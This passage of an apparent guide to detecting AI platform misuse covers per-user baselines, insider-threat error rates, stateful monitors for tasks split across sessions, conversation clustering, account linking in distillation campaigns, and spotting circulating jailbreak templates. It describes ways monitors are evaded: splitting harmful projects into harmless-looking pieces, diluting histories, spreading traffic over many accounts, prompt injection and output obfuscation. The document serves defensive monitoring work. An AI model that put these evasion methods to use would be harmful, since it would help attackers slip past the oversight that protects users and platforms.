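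Odd tool calls matter most when the model acts as an agent. Besides counting calls, a platform can note combinations that are new for that user, such as when an assistant that has only searched documents exports a customer database. Hidden instructions in a document can also cause such a call, so the analyst should check what the agent had just read before counting the call towards the user's score.

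### New, shared and automated accounts

All of these comparisons depend on a stable history, and many accounts lack one. For a new account, the platform can begin with the average of similar accounts and give the user's own record more weight as it grows:

baseline = (n × own average + m × peer average) ÷ (n + m)

Here n is the number of days of history, and m determines how slowly the peers' influence fades. With m = 15 and peers who average 4 files, a new employee who averages 10 has a baseline of 5.5 after five days and 8.8 after sixty. Somebody who misuses the account from the first day gradually makes the misuse look normal, so it is worth keeping a fixed limit as well, such as a maximum number of restricted files in the first month.

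A shared account has plenty of history, but that history combines several people's behaviour, so a sudden change in one person is hard to detect. Suppose 50 people use one account, and each opens an average of 4 files a day with a standard deviation of 2. If they act independently, the account averages 200 files a day with a standard deviation of about 14. When one person jumps from 4 files to 22, the account's z-score is 18 ÷ 14, or about 1.3. If that person had a separate record, the z-score would be 18 ÷ 2, or 9. Where the product supplies end-user identifiers, the platform can solve this problem by keeping a separate record for each person.

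Network addresses are a poor way to identify users. Deshmukh and colleagues found near-identical prompts under different addresses, concluded that one person had usually moved between networks, and merged those addresses into a single inferred user. They acknowledge that strangers who copied a prompt from the same forum would look identical. This may not matter much in a study of storytelling, but in a search for jailbreaks it would make a template spreading among strangers look like the work of one very busy user.

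An automated agent that runs the same job every night has a steadier pattern than an employee, but that pattern can change overnight when its developer changes the code. The platform should start a new baseline with each release of the agent and keep a list of the tools, data and hours that the job requires. It should also log the agent separately from its owner, or a thousand nightly file reads will dominate the owner's baseline. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) also used timing, rating alerts as riskier when they came at irregular intervals, because harmless automated tasks usually run on a schedule.

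Microsoft Purview uses set thresholds for agents. itelio's *Microsoft Purview*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, describes a "Risky Agents" policy that applies automatically to every agent hosted in Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry. Its signals include risky prompts, sensitive responses, visits to risky websites and access to priority files. Such thresholds work from an agent's first day, but Microsoft advises employers to tune the policy to their own needs.

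### What Microsoft's workplace tools do

Purview Insider Risk Management follows much of the procedure above for employees, but according to Microsoft, an employee covered by a policy gets no risk score until a triggering event occurs. Under the policy for departing staff, for example, the event can be a leaving date from the personnel system. Indicators such as copying data to personal cloud storage count towards a score only once the event has occurred. If nothing triggered the policy, the salesperson would never get a score, however much their requests changed. Microsoft's *MC1102774*, a notice to administrators, announces an option to use risky or sensitive AI activity as the triggering event.

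Microsoft's *RM559992*, an entry in its product roadmap, lists four indicators for AI use: risky prompts and sensitive responses, each in Copilot and in other enterprise AI apps. Employers can also include matches from Prompt Shields, Microsoft's filter for jailbreak attempts. Another indicator brings in serious alerts from the rules that stop sensitive data from leaving the company. It covers matches in email and stored documents but not in Copilot conversations, so an employer who wants to monitor Copilot also needs the AI indicators.

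Purview makes both comparisons in the worked example. An optional "booster" raises a person's score when their activity is above their usual level for that day. Microsoft's *MC694126* (2023) announced a better model of each person's history and warned that organisations might see fewer boosted activities as a result. Other boosters raise the score of anyone with a past confirmed violation, or of senior staff who handle a lot of sensitive material. These boosters make an alert more likely based on judgements about how much harm a person could do, rather than on how unusual their behaviour is.

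The peer comparison adds up everything a user has sent out of the company over 30 days and checks whether the total exceeds the norm for the organisation or the user's peer group. Microsoft forms the peer groups from job titles, the management hierarchy and access to shared SharePoint resources, so outdated job titles make the results less accurate. A 30-day total can expose slow change, much as a CUSUM does. In the example, six files a day for 21 working days makes 126 files, against an expected 84 with a standard deviation of about 9, which gives a z-score of 4.6. But Purview's total counts data that leaves the company, so it would probably miss someone who only reads salary figures in a Copilot answer.

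A high score can have consequences before anyone reviews it. Microsoft says AI indicators can feed into Adaptive Protection, which assigns employees a risk level and can tighten their access or data controls based on that level. Employers should be cautious about connecting an untested anomaly measure to Adaptive Protection.

Defender's anomaly alerts are less suitable for judging individuals because most of their baselines describe the use of a whole AI resource, such as one company's deployment of a model. The volume alert compares the number of requests and responses with the resource's past use, and the sensitive-data alert looks for types of information that have not appeared in its responses before. If hundreds of employees share the deployment, one person's new interest in salaries may not trigger either alert. Defender is better at detecting stolen access to the whole resource. It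 also has an alert that needs no baseline, which detects login details in a model's response.

### What insider-threat studies have measured

Evidence about error rates comes mainly from research on insider threats, in which employees, or thieves using their accounts, misuse legitimate access. Many studies use the CERT datasets, synthetic records of logins, email, web use and file access with planted insiders. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, tested their system on CERT records of 252 users over 501 days. They compared simple rules and thresholds with a version that raised an alert only when several kinds of evidence agreed. Canale made a similar comparison in the simulated company:

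| Study | Detector | False alarms a day | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale | Behaviour baselines alone | 317 | 56% of attacks |
| Canale | Baselines combined with tuned rules | 11 | 63% of attacks |
| Kausar and colleagues | Rules and thresholds | 80 | 100% of insiders |
| Kausar and colleagues | Several kinds of evidence required | 6 | 81% of insiders |

Baselines alone are not enough. Canale's baselines produced more than one false alarm per employee per day, although they also covered devices and software. When Canale allowed only ten false alarms a day, the baselines found 7% of attacks. Canale improved the results by keeping the same baselines, adding rules with exceptions for known harmless activity, and then discounting common signals.

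Kausar and colleagues call CERT a real enterprise dataset, but it isn't one, and it contains far more insiders than a real company would. Their percentages are consistent with 70 insiders among the 252 users. If so, even the stricter system flagged 42 of the 182 innocent users (23%) at least once during the 501 days. At the same rates, a company with 20,000 employees, 20 of them insiders, would catch about 16 insiders and flag about 4,600 innocent people.

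Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, show how ROC-AUC, a common measure, can hide this problem. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. For one type of short attack in a CERT dataset, their detector scored 0.98 out of 1 on ROC-AUC but only 0.23 on PR-AUC, which summarises precision across different levels of recall. The harmful days were so rare that false alarms outnumbered them.

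They also found that the best length of time to examine depends on the attack. For attacks of about a day or two, 24-hour windows worked best, and nearly all of the useful information came from whether any activity occurred in a given hour or two, rather than how much. For longer campaigns, 96-hour windows worked best, and the amount of activity helped too. Short attacks were much harder to pick out from other people's harmless activity. For finding users with several suspicious days, scoring a six-day period by its worst two days worked better than using its worst three. Beadles and Cain chose some of their settings based on performance on the test data, so the exact scores are probably optimistic, but the difference between short and long attacks seems plausible.

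If a company already has too many alerts, ranking them can help even without a new detector. Uetz and colleagues scored each alert by its severity, how many others there were for the same user or machine, how varied and rare they were, and how irregular their timing was. These scores had an average ROC-AUC of 0.92 across eight datasets, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. The method needs no training data, so it is easy to try first. Most of the data came from security testbeds where researchers had staged the attacks.

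New kinds of attack are a bigger worry than ranking. Canale wrote ten attack types after tuning the rules. On these, recall fell from 85% to 22% for the rules and from 97% to 30% for a system that combined signals across linked accounts and machines. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems detected the activity of a team of authorised testers only once within the limit of ten false alarms a day. This was an unusually hard test because the records came from a single source and lacked the identity data a company would normally have.

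None of these figures measures a change in how someone uses an AI assistant. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which presents a newer synthetic benchmark, points out that CERT predates large language models. CERT also lacks the kind of workplace chat and shared documents that assistants now search.

The best figures from live use are for general security alerts. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports on an AI agent that looks for threats in customers' systems. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts, and 80.1% were correct. The share was lowest, at 72.9%, for alerts about the first stage of an attack, when there is little context and an intruder's login can resemble an employee's harmless but unusual one. Customers could grade only the alerts they received, so the agent could still have missed many attacks.

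## Detecting misuse spread over many requests or many accounts

Tests for a sudden change in someone's behaviour miss some misuse because it involves no unusual day or request. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at every stage of recruitment. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do every day, but used the responses to commit fraud.

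Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger operation, in which a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users, who had to pay once they ran out of free messages. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app. No single exchange among the roughly 2.36 million messages revealed the deception or the payments.

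Each piece has honest uses, so refusing the pieces would not solve the problem. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask a model to build a login page, and ten of them are preparing phishing sites to steal passwords. Flagging everyone who asked would give a precision of 0.1%. Now suppose one in twenty of the honest users also asks for a password-reset email, and one in twenty of those asks for a third component that phishing sites need. About 25 honest users and the ten attackers would then have asked for all three, so flagging only those users would give a precision of 29%. The real figure would be lower, since web developers often need all three for the same job, but the combination is still much better evidence of misuse than any one piece.

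Splitting up a project can also make models more likely to help. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models the parts of two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device. They counted a run as a success for the attacker if the models supplied at least half of what the project needed. When all the parts came in one prompt, 18.7% of runs succeeded. The share rose to 26% when the parts came one after another in a single conversation, and to 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Two of the nine models showed no meaningful rise.

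### Monitors with memory

Researchers call a monitor stateful if it carries information from one request to the next. The simplest kind rereads an account's last few dozen requests whenever a new one arrives. This works when the harmful requests are close together, but if enough harmless requests come between them, the earlier harmful ones are no longer among those it rereads.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues proposed a monitor that keeps a user's most suspicious requests instead of the latest. A safety classifier scores every request, and the monitor stores the 30 with the highest scores. Each time the user sends a new request, a language model reads the stored ones and judges whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the platform denies further requests.

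The results are AUC scores, the same measure as ROC-AUC in the insider-threat studies. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, judged prompts one at a time and scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of split-up tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised its score on split-up tasks to 0.76. Adding the store of suspicious prompts raised this small model's score only slightly further, to 0.79, but raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. A platform that adds memory should therefore expect to need a better model as well.

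The harmless users in the test also asked difficult technical questions, which made the test harder. The monitor could link all of a user's requests through one stable identifier, but even with this advantage, false positives rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's traffic.

A sequential monitor rereads the whole conversation after each message and estimates whether the requests add up to a harmful goal. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed one in 2025 and, according to Pramod and colleagues, found that it still performed well on cheap models. But if all messages are the same length, the monitor reads the equivalent of n(n + 1)/2 messages over a conversation of n messages. For 70 messages, that is 2,485, or about 35 times as much as reading each message once. For an account with 2,000 messages, it is about 1,000 times as much. A sequential monitor is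 therefore practical for a single conversation, but a longer history needs to be compressed first.

Hierarchical summarisation is one way to compress usage data. A model summarises each interaction separately, and then a model combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern of use. Anthropic proposed the method in 2025. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested it on agents that operate a computer. The method caught more misuse than a monitor that read the agent's actions and written reasoning directly, and the gain was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method's weakness is that the first summaries leave out details before anyone knows which ones will matter. A summary such as "helped with a login page" might omit that the page copied a bank's logo.

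Isak and Dressman try to avoid this problem by keeping an inventory of what the model has already produced for each user. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain. A phishing attack might need three components:

| Session | Login form | Email template | Hosting instructions |
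|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build a members' page | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Plan a holiday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Improve the members' page | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Write a password-reset email | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inventory | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An entry in the inventory is 1 if any session has a 1 in that column. The user in the example has two of the three components, and the platform raises an alert when this proportion passes its chosen threshold. Harmless or repeated sessions don't change the inventory, so they can't dilute the evidence. The platform also needs to read each session only once. Isak and Dressman ignore what users say they want because anyone can describe a request as homework.

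They compared the inventory with two alternatives on 336 scenarios, using the same language model as the judge in all three:

| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 45% | 96% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 72% | 95% |
| Keeps an inventory | 75% | about 95% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. The inventory beats the 20 messages by three points, or about five scenarios if half of them were harmful. The inventory held up better when the researchers filled the history with many copies of one session. The copies took up the limited space for suspicious messages, and recall fell to 43% for the 20 messages, compared with 66% for the inventory. Removing near-duplicates before ranking the messages would probably close much of that gap.

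The inventory can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, and the experiment covered just two attacks. Entries never expire, so a busy web agency might eventually collect every component of a phishing kit through honest work. A platform could let old entries expire, but it would then miss very slow projects. It could also raise the threshold for customers whose work explains the components.

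The store of 20 messages follows a design from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 26 types of attack spread over sessions. The paper ties each type to one of seven "identity anchors", which specify what has to be linked before the events count as a violation. These anchors are useful to anyone designing a monitor with memory, because a shared account is only one of the possible links.

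### Finding the moment when harm begins

The Oxford benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, published in October 2026, tests whether monitors raise the alarm at the right time. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user splits up a harmful task. Others involve prompt injection, where somebody has hidden an instruction in a web page or email that the agent reads. The benchmark also includes harmless counterparts, and copies of harmful conversations in which the agent refuses partway through.

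The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups. These are the results for four of them on split-up tasks, with Google's open model Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false positive rate of up to 10%:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole record | The intent behind the requests | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
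| Whole record | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a model has quoted from the record | The quoted passages | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole record raises recall from 78% to about 95%. But even the best set-up raises its first flag at the right time, after the first harmful commitment and before the goal is completed, in only half of the harmful conversations. Almost all of the mistimed flags come too early. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, most were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared.

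How much this matters depends on what a flag triggers. If an analyst reviews the account the next day, a flag that comes four messages early makes little difference. An automatic block that early would interrupt work that might still be innocent, and the platform would have little evidence to show a customer who complained. Some of the error also comes from how strict the measure is. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as correct raised the in-window share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five set-ups the researchers checked.

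Monitors that judged actions also made mistakes on refusals, flagging 28% to 48% of the conversations on most models even when the agent refused at the first harmful step. An account-level monitor that counts these flags would accumulate evidence against users who never received any harmful help. Repeated attempts can still be worth knowing about, but the platform should use an outcome field in its log to record them separately from successes.

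Whether a monitor judges intent or actions barely affects its AUC on split-up tasks but makes a large difference for prompt injection. In prompt injection, where the user is usually the victim, the monitor that judged the intent behind the requests scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while the one that judged the agent's actions scored 0.985.

One Gemma model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated their tools. Language models also labelled where the harm began in the split-up tasks, and two models chose the same message in only 67.5% of 40 sampled conversations. The researchers picked the timing thresholds on the test data, and choosing them beforehand lowered Gemma's in-window share by about 12 percentage points on average. The real timing results are therefore probably worse than those in the table.

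### How Clio groups conversations

When misuse is spread over many accounts, a longer memory for each account doesn't help much, because no account contains enough of the evidence. The platform has to compare accounts with each other. Anthropic built a system named Clio to find patterns across large samples of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

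1. **Extract facets.** A facet is an attribute of a conversation, such as its language, its number of turns or the task the user wants done. Ordinary code counts the turns, while a language model writes a short summary of the task.
2. **Turn the summaries into embeddings.** An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so summaries with similar meanings get similar lists.
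3. **Group the embeddings with k-means.** The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. For a large sample, k can run into the thousands.
4. **Describe each cluster.** A model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a short description.
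5. **Build a hierarchy.** A model groups the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen categories and work down.

The results appear on a map that analysts can colour by another facet, such as language or growth rate.

The choice of facet in the first step largely determines what Clio can find. Summaries of topic will scatter conversations that share a jailbreak template across clusters according to their payloads, while summaries of prompting style should keep them together. An analyst looking for coordinated accounts should therefore run Clio at least twice, with different facets. Cluster boundaries are also partly arbitrary, because conversations vary continuously and k-means always divides them into k groups. A campaign can be split between two clusters, so it makes sense to check the clusters closest to any suspicious one.

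A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. Reading and summarising the conversations with a small model cost $45.00, labelling the clusters $3.75, and building the hierarchy $0.06. At the same prices, reading alone would cost about $2,500 for 100,000 agent sessions of 100,000 tokens each, so a platform with many agents would probably have to use a sample or existing summaries.

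To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 known categories, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to a category. It reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of conversations, about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers suggest that it fell because some categories overlapped and because the models were evasive about harmful material, both when writing the conversations and when summarising them.

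Safety teams care more about the 84%. Both tests measured whether conversations were put under the right broad heading, not how many abusive campaigns Clio would find. A separate manual review is more reassuring about the individual steps. Reviewers checked 200 summaries, half of them of conversations that safety tools had flagged, and judged 96% accurate. Most of the bad summaries came from long conversations on several topics, where the model had left out some requests. The reviewers also found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there.

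### What Clio found and what it misses

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases of abuse that Clio exposed on Anthropic's consumer service:

- **Search spam.** A large cluster came from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but an investigation found that the accounts were coordinated.
- **Explicit role-play.** Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw the model into sexual role-play. Anthropic wouldn't usually remove an account for a single violation of this kind, and it removed these because they were working together.
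- **Resold access.** Heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people who were selling access to Claude without permission.

In all three cases, authorised staff reviewed the conversations after Clio identified the cluster. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone. For this work, it switches off some of Clio's privacy measures so that staff can trace a cluster back to accounts.

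Several of the campaigns varied their wording enough to defeat a simple text search, but Clio grouped them anyway because it compares meaning.

Clio is also useful when a team doesn't know what to look for. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and it ran Clio on a large sample of the conversations in which the model did so. Before the US elections that year, it used a model to pick out conversations about American politics, then clustered them. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid. Clustering a narrow selection makes small patterns easier to see because it leaves out the millions of requests for help with code.

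Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't find rare events, such as a single example of extreme misuse. Their cost estimate assumes clusters of 100 conversations, where one dangerous conversation among 99 harmless ones would barely affect the cluster's title. A map with no harmful clusters therefore doesn't prove that no misuse occurred. Safety classifiers are needed to catch single events, and Anthropic also uses Clio to check those classifiers.

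Clio also detects accounts doing the same task more easily than accounts doing different parts of one project. The spam accounts stood out because they were all doing the same thing. If several accounts each work on a different part of a project, their requests may have little in common, and grouping by topic could scatter them. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built to catch distributed cyberattacks partly solves this. It turns each new request into an embedding, adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier activity from all users, and updates the cluster's centre. A second monitor then analyses the related sessions together and assesses whether they form one attack. Requests to map a network and to test a login are close enough in meaning that they can end up in the same cluster, but requests from a project that involves chemistry, printing and postage might not be.

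*TwinGate* (2026) presents a defence for traffic that a platform can't trace to users. It added less than 300 milliseconds to 99% of requests even under heavy load, so accuracy is a bigger concern than speed. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version and found that some settings blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary, unrelated requests. They conclude that monitors that remember past requests cannot both stop split-up misuse and rarely block honest users, unless accounts can be reliably linked or new identities carry a real cost.

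### Linking accounts

A platform can link accounts through their payments, timing, network details and prompts. Each of these has innocent explanations:

| Shared feature | What it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One buyer behind many accounts | An employer or parent who pays for several people |
| Timing | One program that directs many accounts | The same office hours, or jobs that start on the hour |
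| Network address | One operator or reseller | A university, a mobile network or a company's private network |
| Prompt structure | One script, or a template in circulation | A popular app, a public template or a class assignment |

The best-documented examples involve distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to do it covertly with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes campaigns to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which together made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

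The accounts in the DeepSeek campaign had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, as if one program were balancing the load among them. Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to the model, which made the coordination harder to see. Anthropic connected this traffic to Moonshot through metadata that matched the public profiles of its senior staff.

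The prompts were another clue. Tens of thousands of variations on the same request, sent from hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill, look like the production of training data. Each request can be harmless by itself, like the February report's example, which asks for careful data analysis. Distillation tends to involve a huge number of similarly structured prompts on a few subjects, whereas a large company's staff would ask about many things in many ways.

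Accounts that change their behaviour at the same time can be better evidence of coordination than accounts that are active at the same time. Accounts in one time zone all get busy in the morning, so a platform should remove the usual daily cycle before comparing them. Unrelated customers are less likely to change their behaviour together. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also reported in September that when it banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. An analyst could look for accounts whose activity jumps in the hours after a ban and whose requests resemble those from the banned accounts.

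To combine such signals, a platform needs to account for how common each one is. One simple weight, similar to those that search engines use for rare words, is:

weight = log₁₀(N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of accounts on the platform and n is the number that share the feature. On a platform with a million accounts, a card that four accounts share has a weight of 5.4. A network address that 20,000 accounts share has a weight of 1.7, and a prompt structure from an app with 50,000 accounts has a weight of 1.3. Two accounts that have only the address and the app in common score 3.0, well below the 5.4 for sharing the card alone.

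Adding weights makes sense only if the features are independent. Colleagues in one office share an address, a company card and working hours for the same reason, so adding all three weights would count one fact three times.

### What the distillation campaigns mean for account limits

Many platforms limit how much each account can use. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account over the full length of the campaigns, which might not exceed any reasonable limit. Usage per account varied widely, however. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic calls "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

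In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the largest such campaign it had measured. It is impossible to calculate a total per account, because the report doesn't give the number of accounts for the whole period. The figure of more than 3,500 accounts belongs to the peak, when they made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The first of two main pools alone contained nearly 5,000 accounts. Daily rates are a better basis for comparison:

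| Activity reported in September 2026 | Requests | Accounts | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit of 500 requests a day would have restricted Alibaba's accounts at the peak, but wouldn't have touched the average account in the other two rows. Lowering it to five would catch Moonshot's accounts along with nearly everyone who uses the service for work. Even where a limit applies, its main effect is to increase the number of accounts that an operation needs:

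accounts needed = total requests per day ÷ daily limit per account

If each account is limited to 500 requests a day, sending 3 million requests in a day takes 6,000 accounts. According to Anthropic, one proxy network, which resells access through its own accounts, was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so a low daily total is no evidence that an account is innocent. The limit is still worthwhile because each account takes money and effort to create, and every extra account is another chance to find a shared card or address.

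Limits work better when they apply to a linked group of accounts. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts averaged six requests a day each, or about 30,000 a day in total. A platform that had linked them could have set a limit for the group or asked for proof of identity. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one.

The Moonshot case would also have been hard to detect from its prompts. Moonshot was forwarding requests from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model, so the prompts would have been about as varied as those of other users. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so network and account details were probably more useful than the text.

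### False links

Comparing every account with every other creates many chances for error. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so even a test that wrongly links only one in a million unrelated pairs would produce about 500,000 false links.

The errors also spread, because a platform that links A to B and B to C will usually put all three in one group. If 500,000 false links fell at random among a million accounts, each account would have one on average. According to random-network theory, separate groups start to merge into a giant one at this point. With twice as many false links, about 80% of all accounts would end up in the same group. In practice, false links are less random because they concentrate around busy networks and popular apps, which makes it even easier for one shared address to join thousands of unrelated accounts.

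To keep the groups manageable, the platform can ignore any feature shared by more than, say, 50 accounts and require two independent kinds of evidence for the remaining links. It can also store the reason for each link, so that a reviewer who discovers that an address belongs to a university can remove every link that depended on it. These rules will miss some real connections, especially among resellers that send many customers through a few addresses. Sun and colleagues point out that linking unrelated people can also harm them, because a monitor that combines their harmless requests can mistake them for one harmful project.

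Even a correct link between accounts may not identify who is responsible. The proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A link through such a network shows that the accounts share a reseller, but the platform must then compare prompts and timing to tell the reseller's customers apart. When a key is stolen, the account belongs to a real business, so linking it to a campaign identifies the victim instead of the attacker. A sudden change from the business's usual behaviour would suggest theft, and the platform could then replace the key without closing the account.

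Popular apps create false links between users by adding the same text to everyone's prompts. If a homework app puts the same 600 words of instructions before every question, a system that compares whole prompts will treat requests from the app's users as nearly identical. The requests may also look like a jailbreak template spreading among strangers, since both combine a long fixed text with a short part that changes. A platform can keep a list of the fixed instructions that known apps send and remove them before comparing prompts, so that it compares only what each user wrote.

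## Finding signs of a new jailbreak in the traffic

Some repeated text remains in prompts after a platform removes the fixed text that known apps add. Part of it may be a jailbreak template that users are copying from one another.

### How jailbreaks spread

Inventing a jailbreak for a well-defended model takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest to get past an early set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded with the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they took about 50 hours each on average. Experts can be much faster. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

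Copying somebody else's jailbreak is usually much easier than writing a new one. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of this copying, *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and researchers' public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and found 1,405 jailbreaks among them. They traced jailbreaks to 803 accounts. Of these, 79% had shared only one, but 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

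Shen and colleagues then grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 clusters. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger ones came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. They suggest that people pass on and adapt a jailbreak that works, while one that doesn't spread soon disappears. Their figures count only people who posted a jailbreak, so the number who used it was probably much higher.

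New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 jailbreaks from online communities between January and May 2025 and saw 42.9% of them first on Discord.

Piet and colleagues built a similar process into their dataset, assuming two kinds of user. Novices choose a jailbreak in proportion to its total votes on JailbreakChat, and experienced users in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. If that is roughly right, a new template first attracts a small group of experienced users and then, more slowly, a larger group of novices. A platform that notices the first group can act before most of the misuse happens.

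Copied jailbreaks are detectable because most people change little except the request they add. The average jailbreak in Shen and colleagues' collection was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. If two unrelated users add different 20-token requests to a template of that length, more than 96% of each prompt is the same.

Every copy also gives the platform another chance to notice. If a detector catches each successful use with probability p, the chance that it catches at least one of n uses is:

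1 − (1 − p)^n

If detections were independent, a detector that catches only 20% of a jailbreak's uses would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20 uses. The real chance is lower, because a template that evades a detector once will often evade it again. Repeated uses still make detection more likely, because different payloads produce different responses, some of which are easier to recognise.

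Strange wording is a less reliable sign of a jailbreak. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations, using 2.2 million conversations from public datasets. They found very little difference on measures such as vocabulary, predictability and how far the text could be compressed. The largest difference was in length, but a user's message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from an ordinary conversation only about 60% of the time. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, so their sample probably includes many exchanges of insults and leaves out politely worded jailbreak templates. Despite this limitation, the result is a good reason not to rely on jailbreaks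 looking odd.

### A harmful response to an unflagged prompt

The most direct sign of a new jailbreak is a harmful response to a prompt that the safety classifier rated as harmless. The platform can search its usage data each night for exchanges in which the prompt scored low for harm and the response scored high. Anthropic runs this kind of delayed analysis partly to find jailbreaks in use. Its classifiers can be more accurate than the real-time ones because no user is waiting for a reply.

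The classifier should read the response together with the prompt, because in attacks called output obfuscation the response looks harmless by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), testers attacking a system that scored prompts and responses separately found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. When the system scored each response in the context of its prompt, testers found two in 226,000 queries. The second rate is about half the first, although two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

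Most harmful responses don't come from jailbreaks. Models sometimes answer harmful requests that they should have refused, and moderation tools sometimes flag harmless responses. Piet and colleagues ran about 19,700 prompts from WildChat through an open Mistral model and read the 1,200 prompts whose responses a moderation tool had flagged. Only 54 of them, or 4.5%, were jailbreaks. At that rate, an analyst would read about 22 flagged exchanges to find one jailbreak, though the proportion will differ for a model with stronger training.

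The analyst can shorten the search by starting with prompts that share a long passage with prompts from other accounts. Replaying a template with other payloads can settle many doubtful cases. Plainly worded harmful requests that the model answered are still worth reviewing, because they show where its training is weak.

### A falling refusal rate

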